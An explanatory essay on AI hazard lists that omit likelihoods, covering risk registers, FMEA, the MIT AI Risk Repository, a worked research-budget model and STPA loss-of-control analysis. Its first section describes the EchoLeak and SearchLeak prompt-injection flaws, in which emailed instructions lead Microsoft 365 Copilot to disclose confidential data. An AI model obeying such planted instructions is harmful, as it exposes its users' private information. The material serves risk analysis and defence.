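# Listing AI Hazards Without Likelihoods: Effects on Safety Research Priorities

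## Hazards, risks and four ways of recording them

A catalogue of AI hazards lists ways that artificial intelligence could cause harm. For example, a hiring system could discriminate, a criminal could use a chatbot to write malware, or a capable system could pursue goals its developers never intended. Academics, companies and governments have published dozens of these catalogues, most of them since 2020. Many describe what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Researchers, funders and regulators consult these lists when they decide what to work on, so a list without likelihoods could steer them to the wrong problems. The vocabulary for discussing this is older than the AI lists, and much of it comes from arguments about nuclear reactors.

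### Hazard and risk

Risk analysts distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", though the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. A hazard is something that could cause harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who sails on it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the liner acts as a safeguard.

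On their account, asking about a risk means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form a triplet of a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and an amount of damage *x*. The risk of a course of action is the whole set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}. In a footnote, they defined hazard as the same set without the probabilities, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}. An unweighted list, meaning one that gives no likelihoods for its entries, is close to this definition of hazard. Some unweighted lists name only the scenarios and don't state the damage.

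The damage term is usually called severity, and the probability term is usually called likelihood. Likelihood can mean a frequency, which is a count over repeated trials, or a probability, which Kaplan and Garrick used to mean a degree of belief that a person can hold even about an event that has never occurred. They defined it using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Aven (2010) later added a term to the description of risk for the background knowledge and assumptions behind the number. This is useful because a guess can be the same number as an estimate based on decades of records.

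A frequency also needs a denominator, called the exposure. In Kaplan and Garrick's example of a power-station turbine, the data are the number of breakdowns in a given number of operating years. For an AI system, the exposure might be conversations, tasks or miles driven. Ten harmful replies is a rate of one in a thousand if there were ten thousand conversations, but one in a billion if there were ten billion. Someone who hears only that a chatbot gave ten harmful replies cannot tell how frequent they are.

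People often collapse the triplet into one number, the expected loss. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, calculates it in the usual way, by multiplying the yearly probability of an event by its cost. A 1% yearly chance of losing €5 million comes to €50,000 a year. Expected loss makes hazards easy to rank, but Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. One chance in a million of a million deaths has the same expected loss as a single certain death. They preferred to plot a curve showing the probability of at least a given level of damage. Their objection has some force for AI because the same list may include both rude chatbots and human extinction.

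### One fault in four formats

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email an employee instructions meant for the assistant, which would follow them and disclose confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection and named this instance EchoLeak. Dissent (2025), in *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts*, reported that the flaw scored 9.3 on the standard ten-point scale for the severity of software flaws, and that Microsoft had fixed it and knew of no attack that used it. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a related flaw from a year later, SearchLeak, as a combination of prompt injection with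 ordinary web security flaws.

An organisation could write down a fault like this in at least four ways.

| Format | Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Owner and planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted list | Yes | No | Sometimes, in words | No |
| Risk register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Yes, by component | Rating from 1 to 10 | Rating from 1 to 10 | Yes |
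| Incident database | An event or near miss | No | Sometimes | No |

An **unweighted list** records the fault as an entry such as "attackers may manipulate AI assistants through malicious inputs", filed under security. A reader learns that such an attack can happen. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) divides risk assessment into identification of hazards and analysis of their likelihood and severity. An unweighted list covers only identification.

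A **risk register** is a table in which an organisation keeps an up-to-date row for each risk. In *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) recommend that organisations document the likelihood and impact of each threat so that they can later set priorities among them. With invented figures, the row for the email assistant might list the risk that an outsider extracts confidential mail through hidden instructions, a likelihood of 5% a year, an impact of €2 million, the head of IT security as owner, and, as treatment, blocking the assistant from sending data outside the company. The expected loss is €100,000 a year, which the company can compare with the expected loss from stolen laptops. The 5% may be a poor guess, but a colleague can object to it because it is written down.

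**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** dates from about 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team goes through a product or process piece by piece and asks how each piece could fail. A failure mode is one specific way, such as a headlight switch sticking in the "on" position in cold weather. The form has columns for the failure's cause, its effect, the existing controls, and the person who must improve them by a given date. According to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the team rates severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection from 1 to 10. A 10 for detection means that existing checks would probably miss the fault.

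Traditionally, the team multiplied the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000. Suppose the email team rates the failure mode "assistant treats message text as a command" at severity 9, occurrence 4 and detection 7, which gives 252. The developers then add a filter and an alarm on outgoing data and re-rate occurrence at 2 and detection at 4, which lowers the number to 72.

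Barsalou gives two cases that show the problem with the product. A failure that threatens life, with ratings of 10, 6 and 2, scores 120. A failure that customers would hardly notice, with ratings of 2, 6 and 10, also scores 120. Practitioners knew about this problem. According to Quality Digest (2020), the older method called for attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product. The AIAG (2008), an American car-industry body, had also advised in its manual against using the product as the main measure of risk. In 2019 the AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists among the main changes a set of "action priority" tables that replace the product.

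The team looks up its three ratings in these tables to get a result of high, medium or low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. The life-threatening failure gets a high result and the barely noticeable one a low result. If the result is high, the team must act or write down why the present controls are enough. The email fault drops from high to low after the improvements.

To see how much the two methods differ, Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings. Of the 3,199 with a high priority, 249 had a product below 100, the cut-off chosen for the comparison, while 625 combinations with a low priority had a product of 100 or more. The ratings were random, so these counts don't show how often the methods disagree in real factories. The car industry no longer gives likelihood equal weight, but a very low likelihood can still override severity. With an occurrence rating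 of 1, which can mean that the cause cannot arise at all, the priority is low at every severity, even 10.

FMEA has its own weaknesses. An occurrence rating is a rank that a team agrees on, not a measured probability, and experiments would be needed to find out whether another team would choose the same rank. Barsalou also notes that the method tends to miss failures that need several events at once. SearchLeak, which combines prompt injection with web flaws, is one such failure.

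**Incident database.** This kind of record starts with an event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists the developer, the deployer and the parties harmed, and links each incident to press reports, including Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025). The OECD runs a similar monitor. Its SearchLeak entry includes a field for explaining why the case counts as an "incident or hazard", so a flaw can be recorded before it harms anyone. These records are stronger evidence than an entry on a hazard list, because someone found a real fault in a real product. But they don't provide a rate. Calculating one would require the number of successful attacks and the number of messages Copilot had read, and Microsoft would have to supply the second figure.

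### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative compiled the best-known unweighted list of AI risks from other lists. It currently contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The initiative's own page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from toxic content to the interactions of many AI agents.

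Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built *The AI Risk Repository* from documents that classify AI risks. In April 2024 they searched a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers, and asked experts for more documents. This produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the reviewers' choices ranked the records by likely relevance, and the team stopped screening after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant documents. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Recommendations over the following year added 22 more, bringing the March 2025 version to 65 documents and 1,612 entries.

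One reviewer recorded each risk in the source's terms, with a quotation and page number. Another then coded it by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by subdomain. The subdomains came from an earlier taxonomy of language-model risks, which the team revised until most entries fitted. An entry about an email assistant that obeys a stranger would go under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", probably with the codes human, intentional and post-deployment.

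By Kaplan and Garrick's standard, the repository's entries are hazards rather than risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database "does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks". The gap starts in the source material, where only eight of the 65 documents define risk, though six of those eight definitions mention probability or likelihood.

The share of the repository's entries that describe a hazard does not measure how likely that hazard is. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the entries in the 2025 version and misinformation makes up 4%, but this does not show that system failures are six times as likely as misinformation, or even more likely. An entry records only that an author described a hazard. Authors who divide a topic into many hazards produce more entries than authors who cover it in one paragraph. Authors also repeat each other. Of the 65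 documents, 27 are reviews of earlier literature, so a hazard discussed early can be counted many times without a new case of harm. The selection rules also affect the shares, since the team left out papers in languages other than English and papers about a single sector such as healthcare.

Even as a measure of attention, the counts are unstable, because the ranking of hazards can depend on whether one counts entries or documents. Risks from the interaction of several AI agents account for 3% of entries and appear in 5% of documents. Unequal performance across groups, as when a system works worse for some users than for others, accounts for 1% of entries but appears in 17% of documents. Neither count is based on exposure to the hazards.

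The counts may reflect likelihood to some degree, because specialists presumably write more about what worries them. But they also reflect severity, novelty and what other people are publishing, and nobody can separate these influences using the totals. Slattery and colleagues describe some thinly covered subjects, including AI welfare, as underexplored. Since a high count can suggest that a hazard is important and a low count can suggest that it deserves more work, the counts are a bad guide to where the next grant should go.

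### What people use a list for

The repository is still useful, because most uses of a list do not require likelihoods.

One use of an unweighted list is checking for completeness. The average document in the repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and no document covers more than 19. A developer who relied on a single framework could easily overlook whole classes of hazard, and a longer list is an easy remedy. It should include rare hazards as well as common ones. No list is ever complete, though. Critics of a large reactor safety study raised this objection, and Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding a line for "other" scenarios. The analyst assigns that line a probability based on the evidence that no such scenario has happened so far. An unweighted list can also have an "other" line, but it can't show how much concern that line warrants.

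Another purpose is to establish a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues found that "privacy" refers to different harms in different taxonomies, so an auditor and a developer could agree to test for privacy and then test for different things. Common definitions, which can be written without estimating probabilities, help prevent this.

The dispute is about setting priorities. Slattery and colleagues present the repository as a catalogue, not as an argument that some risks matter more than others. When they suggest using its taxonomy for prioritisation, they add "with expert ratings", acknowledging that the ranking has to come from outside the list. A funder with money for three projects has to weigh 24 subdomains against each other. If the list gives no likelihoods, the funder will assume some, perhaps without noticing, for example by treating every entry as equally probable.

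## What a missing likelihood costs in theory

A simple model of a research budget can show how much is lost by assuming that every hazard on a list is equally likely. The figures are invented and the model leaves out much of what makes research hard to plan, but anyone can check the arithmetic with a calculator.

Suppose five hazards, A to E, would each cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the funder cares about. Their probabilities are 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.1%, so their expected losses are 100, 30, 10, 1 and 1, or 142 in total. The funder has five units of research effort. Spending x units on a hazard cuts its expected loss from L to L·exp(−x), so the first unit removes 63% of the loss and the second removes 63% of what remains.

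Other models use the same exponential form. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power, and multiplies the rate of catastrophe by exp(−S), where S is safety knowledge. Adding log 2, about 0.69, to S halves that rate from then on. Search theory, which US Navy analysts began during the Second World War to find submarines, is an older example. Search theorists often assume that effort y in the right patch of sea finds the target with probability 1 − exp(−y) (Hong, 2023, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*). The chance of missing the submarine is then the same kind of sum as the funder's remaining loss, with the probability that the submarine is in each patch replacing the expected loss from each hazard.

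### Equal effort and the best allocation

A funder without likelihoods might give each hazard one unit. That leaves 142/e, or about 52.

A funder who knows the likelihoods can do better by always putting the next bit of effort where it removes the most loss. Under the exponential assumption, a little extra effort on a hazard removes loss at a rate equal to the loss still there. The funder therefore works only on A until its expected loss has fallen from 100 to 30, which takes ln(100/30) = 1.20 units. A and B are now level, and the funder works on both until each is down to 10, which takes another 2.20 units. The last 1.60 units, split equally among A, B and C, bring each down to 5.87. D and E get nothing, because a unit of effort on either could never remove more than 1. The total remaining loss is 3 × 5.87 + 2, or about 19.6.

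In general, each hazard gets ln(L/λ) units if its expected loss L is above a threshold λ, and none otherwise. Hong describes the threshold as the lowest "rate of return" the searcher will accept. The funder lowers λ until the budget runs out, which happens here at λ = 5.87. D and E would get effort only if the budget exceeded 10.3 units.

| Allocation | A (10%) | B (3%) | C (1%) | D (0.1%) | E (0.1%) | Expected loss left |
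|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Equal effort per hazard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52.2 |
| Best allocation | 2.84 | 1.63 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 19.6 |
| Equal effort per entry, with D listed four times | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 0.63 | 75.6 |
| Best allocation for estimates that swap A and D | 0 | 1.63 | 0.53 | 2.84 | 0 | 112.8 |

The funder would need 9.9 units to get down to 19.6 by splitting effort equally, so in this example knowing the likelihoods is worth about as much as doubling the budget.

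### Split entries and swapped estimates

The allocation under equal effort also depends on how the list divides hazards into entries. Suppose D appears as four separate entries, perhaps because four papers gave it different names. The hazards are the same, but the list now has eight entries, and a funder who treats them equally gives each one 0.625 units. Half the budget then goes to D, which accounts for less than 1% of the expected loss, and the remaining expected loss is about 76 instead of 52.

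Splitting an entry can also help by accident. If the author had split A instead of D, A would have received 2.5 units and only about 31 would have remained. But a funder can't tell from the list whether a split has helped or hurt, and experiments have found that people do divide their effort according to the entries on a list.

Adding likelihoods can make the outcome worse if they are badly wrong. Suppose an estimator mixes up A and D, putting A at 0.1% and D at 10%. The funder follows the rule exactly, spends 2.84 units on D and none on A, and expects a loss of 19.6. The true expected loss is about 113, more than twice what it would have been if effort had been split equally.

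That is the most important result for anyone who wants to add numbers to a hazard list, but the size of the mistake matters too. Swapping A and D makes both estimates wrong by a factor of 100. If the estimator puts A at 1% instead of 10% and gets the rest right, the funder ends up with about 35. If the estimator also puts D at 1%, ten times too high, the result is about 47, still a little better than equal effort. With the other four estimates correct, the estimator would have to underestimate A about 22-fold before the funder would do better to ignore the numbers. So rough estimates are good enough here if they get the order of magnitude roughly right for the hazard that matters most.

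A funder who doubts the estimates can also take less of a gamble than following them completely, by dividing half the budget equally among the hazards and the other half according to the estimates. This leaves about 29 if the estimates are right and 74 if those for A and D are swapped.

Search theorists have studied the same gap between a plan that looks best and one that works. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, gives the example of a searcher who assigns a probability of two thirds to the patch where the target really is. The best plan for those beliefs is less likely to find the target than the best plan for someone who assigned four fifths. This comparison relies partly on hindsight, because the only plan sure to beat all others puts all the effort into the right patch, which requires already knowing where the target is. When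 analysts disagree, they commonly average their probabilities and compute one plan. Hong shows that averaging their separate plans can find the target more reliably.

Poor estimates matter less when the budget is large. Hong proves that as search effort grows, the chance of finding the target approaches certainty even if the searcher's initial beliefs were poor, provided they did not rule out the true location. Similarly, if the funder has 20 units instead of 5, the swapped estimates leave about 15 and equal effort leaves about 2.6. The estimates still do worse, but the difference shrinks from 61 to 12. If the estimator had put A at exactly zero, the funder would never have spent anything on it, however large the budget.

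### When the likelihoods matter

Leaving likelihoods out makes little difference if the hazards are about equally probable. With probabilities of 4%, 3%, 3%, 2.2% and 2%, and severities of 1,000 as before, the expected losses again add up to 142. Equal effort reduces this total to 52.2, and the best allocation reduces it to 50.7. Few funders would pay much for estimates that lowered the expected loss by a further 1.5. When the best allocation gives every hazard some effort, the ratio between the two results is the arithmetic mean of the original expected losses divided by their geometric mean. This ratio stays close to 1 while the losses differ by no more than about a factor of two.

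Likelihoods also matter less if severity varies far more than probability and the list states severity. Suppose five hazards have severities of 10,000, 3,000, 1,000, 100 and 100, and probabilities of 1%, 2%, 1%, 2% and 1%. A funder who knows only the severities and assumes equal probabilities has an expected loss of 26.5, compared with 25.2 under the best allocation and 63.6 under equal effort. Knowing the severities therefore provides almost all of the possible reduction in loss. This fails if the most severe hazards are also by far the rarest, as they are for many kinds of accident, and it is impossible with lists that also omit severity.

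Leaving out likelihoods can make the allocation of effort much worse when a few hazards account for most of the expected loss. If the total stays at 142 but one hazard accounts for 138 of it and the other four for 1 each, equal effort still leaves an expected loss of 52.2, whereas the best allocation leaves 4.9. Risk analysts call a distribution of losses heavy-tailed when rare, extreme values contribute a large part of the total. Some older fields found that their risk was concentrated in a few places once they added likelihoods to their hazard lists.

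*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists heavy tails, sparse data and rapid change among the features that make AI risk difficult to model. It concludes that scenarios without estimates "cannot support real decision-making trade-offs". The five-hazard model supports this conclusion when losses are concentrated, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since a funder facing five similar hazards loses almost nothing by lacking likelihoods. Heavy tails make likelihoods most valuable for rare, extreme events, but those events have the fewest past cases to estimate from.

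The advice to concentrate effort has two exceptions that bear on AI, one of which concerns attackers. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, concluded that a defender should concentrate resources on priority sites when facing chance events, but spread them more widely when facing an adversary who picks the target. In the funder's model, ignoring D and E is sensible only if their probabilities stay at 0.1% after everyone learns that nobody is working on them. That may be true of an accident, but it is less plausible for prompt injection, where an attacker who finds one route blocked can try another. The case for spreading effort is therefore stronger for deliberate misuse than the model implies.

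The other exception is research that reduces many hazards at once. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers all later hazard in the same proportion, so it doesn't need to be divided among entries. Suppose the funder could buy general research that was less effective than targeted work against any one hazard but useful against all five. If a unit of it were at least 40% as effective on each hazard as a targeted unit, spending the whole budget on it would match or beat the best targeted allocation. The funder could make that choice without comparing the hazards. Whether much AI safety research is this general is an open question that can't be resolved from the model.

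### Ranking risks and ranking research

A funder who knew every likelihood could rank the risks but would still not know which research to fund first. The five-hazard model leaves out this problem because it assumes that effort works equally well on every hazard. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, dropped that assumption and simulated budgets for reducing risks when some reductions cost more than others. Choosing by the size of the risk, with formulas such as probability times impact, achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same budget. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. The simulations were simple and their conditions favoured the formulas, but they show that a funder who knows every likelihood can still waste a good part of the budget.

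People who choose between causes often break down the value of extra money into three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem, and it is the only factor that depends on likelihood. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is how large an increase an extra dollar represents.

Tractability can change which hazard to work on first. If effort on A were only a twentieth as effective as effort elsewhere, initial work on A would reduce loss by 5 per unit of effort, compared with 30 for B and 10 for C. A would still be the largest risk, but the funder should start with B.

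Whether an easier problem deserves more effort can depend on the size of the budget. One of Hong's examples has two equally likely patches of sea, one twice as easy to search as the other. With a small budget, the searcher should favour the easy patch. Once the budget passes about 1.4 units, the hard patch should get the larger share, because the easy one needs less effort to finish. A funder can use a tractability score to decide where the next unit should go, but not how to divide a large budget.

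The model accounts for neglectedness through the work that others have already done. If another funder has spent three units on A, A's expected loss has fallen from 100 to about 5, and B and C are better places for new money. (If the estimate of A's likelihood already allows for this work, the funder shouldn't count it again.) The Effective Altruism Forum post *against neglectedness* objects that nobody should take diminishing returns for granted. For example, a new field may achieve little until it has shared methods and enough people, so its early units achieve less than later ones. If so, spreading money thinly would be even worse than the five-hazard model suggests, and a neglected problem could be a poor place for a small grant.

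Scores given to each entry separately also can't capture correlations between projects. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, points out that working down a priority list until the money runs out need not give the greatest benefit when the uncertain benefits of different projects are correlated. For example, the two highest-ranked projects might both rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and both would fail if that reasoning turned out to be unreliable. A funder who wants to avoid getting nothing might prefer to fund one of them and a lower-ranked project that relies on something else.

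Medicine has long distinguished large problems from good research projects. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, note that the burden of a disease helps to identify neglected areas but doesn't show which studies to do within them. They also separate uncertainty about what works from failure to apply what is known. If doctors already have a good treatment and don't use it, another trial may not help. Similarly, a common and harmful AI fault with a known fix is a high priority for the companies that should install the fix, but possibly a low one for researchers.

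Some recent exercises in AI rank research rather than risks. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about areas of AI reliability and security research and ranked the areas by "promise", the product of importance and tractability. Its two-year horizon put slower work at a disadvantage, so it separately identified areas of high importance and low tractability for funders willing to make long-term bets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asked more than 20 experts to name the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective ones. Both are closer than a hazard list to what a funder needs. But a single score for importance combines the experts' views on likelihood and severity, so a reader who disagrees with their view on one of these can't correct the score.

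### When to study the probability itself

The funder could also spend some of the research budget on finding out how likely a hazard is. Decision theorists measure the benefit of this by the value of information, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the recipient used it optimally. Information that would not change any decision has no value in this sense.

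Suppose the funder knows that either A or D has a probability of 10% and the other has 0.1%, but considers both possibilities equally likely. B, C and E are as before. A and D then each have an expected loss of 50.5. The best allocation gives each of them about 1.79 units, B 1.26 and C 0.17, which leaves a total expected loss of 34.9. If the funder learned which hazard was the likely one, it could reallocate the units and reduce the expected loss to 19.6. The information would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 15.3, compared with about 7.5 for a sixth unit of ordinary research.

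A study that determined the unknown probability would therefore be worth funding at any price up to almost 1.9 units, more than a third of the five-unit budget. If it cost one unit, the funder would have four left to spend in the right places and would end up with 26.6, well below 34.9. In this case the unknown probability is the best thing to study, although measuring it makes nothing safer by itself.

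Real studies are less reliable. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which comes from a particular set of data. Suppose a study identifies the likely hazard correctly nine times out of ten. If it is free, the expected loss falls to 27.7, so the study is worth 7.2, less than half the value of perfect information. If it costs one unit, the expected loss is 35.3, slightly worse than with no study. But this calculation covers only one funder and one budget. If other funders can use the result, or the same funder can use it again next year, the study could easily repay its cost.

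The same calculation gives a different answer for hazard E. Under the original figures, if E's probability could be either 0.05% or 0.15%, a threefold difference, its expected loss would be 0.5 or 1.5. Both are far below the threshold of 5.87, so the funder would spend nothing on E in either case, and finding out the true figure has no value to this funder. A hazard list therefore needs precise likelihoods only where they could move an entry across the threshold or substantially change its share of the budget.

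Touzet and colleagues make a related case for numbers in AI risk models, arguing that quantifying uncertainty helps analysts decide what to assess next. Health economists already work this way. In one of Minelli and Baio's examples, officials must decide whether to introduce a cancer screening programme, but are unsure how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it, and what treatment costs. If the analysis shows that uncertainty about the test is the most likely to lead to a wrong decision, a study of the test should come first. By 2015, NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, had promoted and used the method for more than a decade, but organisations that commission research had been much slower to adopt it. The method requires a model of the decision, a common measure of benefit and a starting probability for everything uncertain, so a funder with an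 unweighted list has to make rough estimates before working out which of them to improve.

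## The case for leaving likelihoods out

Some safety engineers and critics of forecasting would advise the funder not to make those rough estimates. In the five-hazard model, a funder who trusts badly wrong estimates can do worse than one who has none, which supports these critics on one point.

### Software without a failure rate

Nancy Leveson of MIT makes the best-known engineering argument against likelihoods. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), she says likelihood is impossible to predict accurately.

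She argues that engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate because pumps wear out more or less at random and there are records of many similar pumps. Software, by contrast, doesn't wear out. Its faults are design faults, which are present from the first day and take effect whenever certain conditions arise. Installing a second copy as a backup doesn't help, because the copy has the same faults.

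Many accidents also happen when no part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software treated these as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Failure rates for the individual parts would not have revealed this danger. Past records are a poor guide too, because people build new systems when they want something different from the old ones, and then change how they use them.

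In one of Leveson's examples, the maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries expected a battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. In another, the official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, because the hardware had backups and the programmers had worked rigorously. Leveson's team found realistic ways for it to happen. The team also analysed a new naval vessel, but its operators relied on the official assessment. Within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine, apparently in a way the team had identified.

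Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal. She doesn't report how many of her team's scenarios never happened. The cases therefore show that official assessors missed real dangers, but not how well her method separates likely dangers from unlikely ones.

Leveson's premise about software is also too strong. A fault that always appears under the same conditions still has a frequency, because those conditions occur at some rate. If one email in 10,000 contains wording that misleads an AI assistant, the assistant will fail about once in 10,000 emails. That rate holds only while the mix of emails stays the same, so her point about changing use still applies, especially where attackers choose the wording. The battery estimate was badly wrong, but two failures were enough to show this because the manufacturer had stated a number.

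Under the international standard IEC 62304, makers of medical software who can't estimate the probability of a software failure assume that it will happen (a probability of 1). They then classify the software mainly by the worst injury that could follow. They can still use probabilities for later steps that don't depend on software, such as whether a wrong dose would injure the patient.

This is a sensible way to decide how carefully to develop one product, but it works less well for comparing many hazards. If every AI failure is assigned a probability of 1, the ranking depends entirely on severity, and any entry that mentions extinction goes to the top.

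### How STPA works

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards that doesn't require likelihoods. It treats safety as a control problem, in which people and machines have to keep a system within safe limits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The analysis has four steps.

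1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One of the six losses here was losing human control over the company's code or infrastructure. One of the eight hazards was having safeguards too weak for the model in use.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code.
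3. They ask how each instruction could be unsafe. It could be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or stopped too soon. For example, the safety team could shut down the agent after it had already done damage.
4. They look for causes. The company's approval procedure might take too long, or a warning might be waiting in a queue.

The analysts turn the results into requirements. In this case, the company must detect when a model has outgrown its safeguards, then either strengthen them or restrict the model. The analysts can set this requirement without estimating how often this will happen. Delay is a realistic problem, since OpenAI has reported a 30-minute delay in reviewing the activity of its internal coding agents.

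In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) also prefer STPA for this subject. They argue that older methods suit systems that don't learn or develop new capabilities, and that an AI system can create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it.

Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating probabilities but decided against it because no catastrophic loss of control has ever occurred, there is no agreed way to divide the path to one into steps, and tests of how models tend to behave are immature. They contrast this with cyberattacks, for which analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of records. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to every AI hazard.

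They also declined to rank their hazards, because the incident and review figures needed to do so are inside the companies. They expect a company with those figures to set the priorities. The analysis would not help an outside funder choose among the eight hazards.

STPA depends on judgement as well. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that engineers have mostly used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft that could crash. People often disagree about which outcomes of an AI system count as harm, so they may disagree at the first step of the analysis.

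### Probabilities without precedents

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to assigning probabilities to harms that have never happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction from AI.

There is no set of past cases from which to estimate the likelihood of extinction by AI. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the result might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that a trend drawn from deaths caused by AI so far would describe current technology, while people are worried about future technology.

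Nobody has a theory of technological progress and government that forecasters could use to estimate the likelihood of AI hazards. Astronomers, by contrast, have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because the physics connects size with frequency.

Estimates of how likely AI hazards are rest on personal judgement, and they differ greatly. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled forecasters.

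Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

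Much of that number comes from having the two people forecast different events, so that luck hides the difference between them. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 events would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. People could in principle check forecasters this way on rare faults that recur across many systems, but not on extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They think a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, and that a guess can't provide one. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using forecasts. A research grant restricts people much less than a ban does, so a weaker estimate may be enough to justify a grant.

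The funder also can't avoid weighting the hazards, even by declining to state likelihoods. Under the assumptions of the five-hazard model, a funder who gives A three units and B one is acting as if A's expected loss were about 7.4 (e²) times B's. These implied weights combine likelihood, severity and tractability, so nobody can work out a probability from a budget.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, depend on a judgement of this kind. A reader objected under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, which defends using probabilities in policy alongside other tools such as scenario planning.

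This argument is a strong reason not to treat a survey average as a measurement, but a weaker reason never to write an estimate down. Nuclear engineers kept estimating the likelihood of reactor accidents even though early estimates were wildly inconsistent too.

### When a risk matrix reverses the ranking

People who distrust precise numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Each cell has a label such as "low" or "high". In the US military's version, a frequent hazard of marginal severity is "serious", while an improbable catastrophe is "medium". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a matrix as one form of risk estimate.

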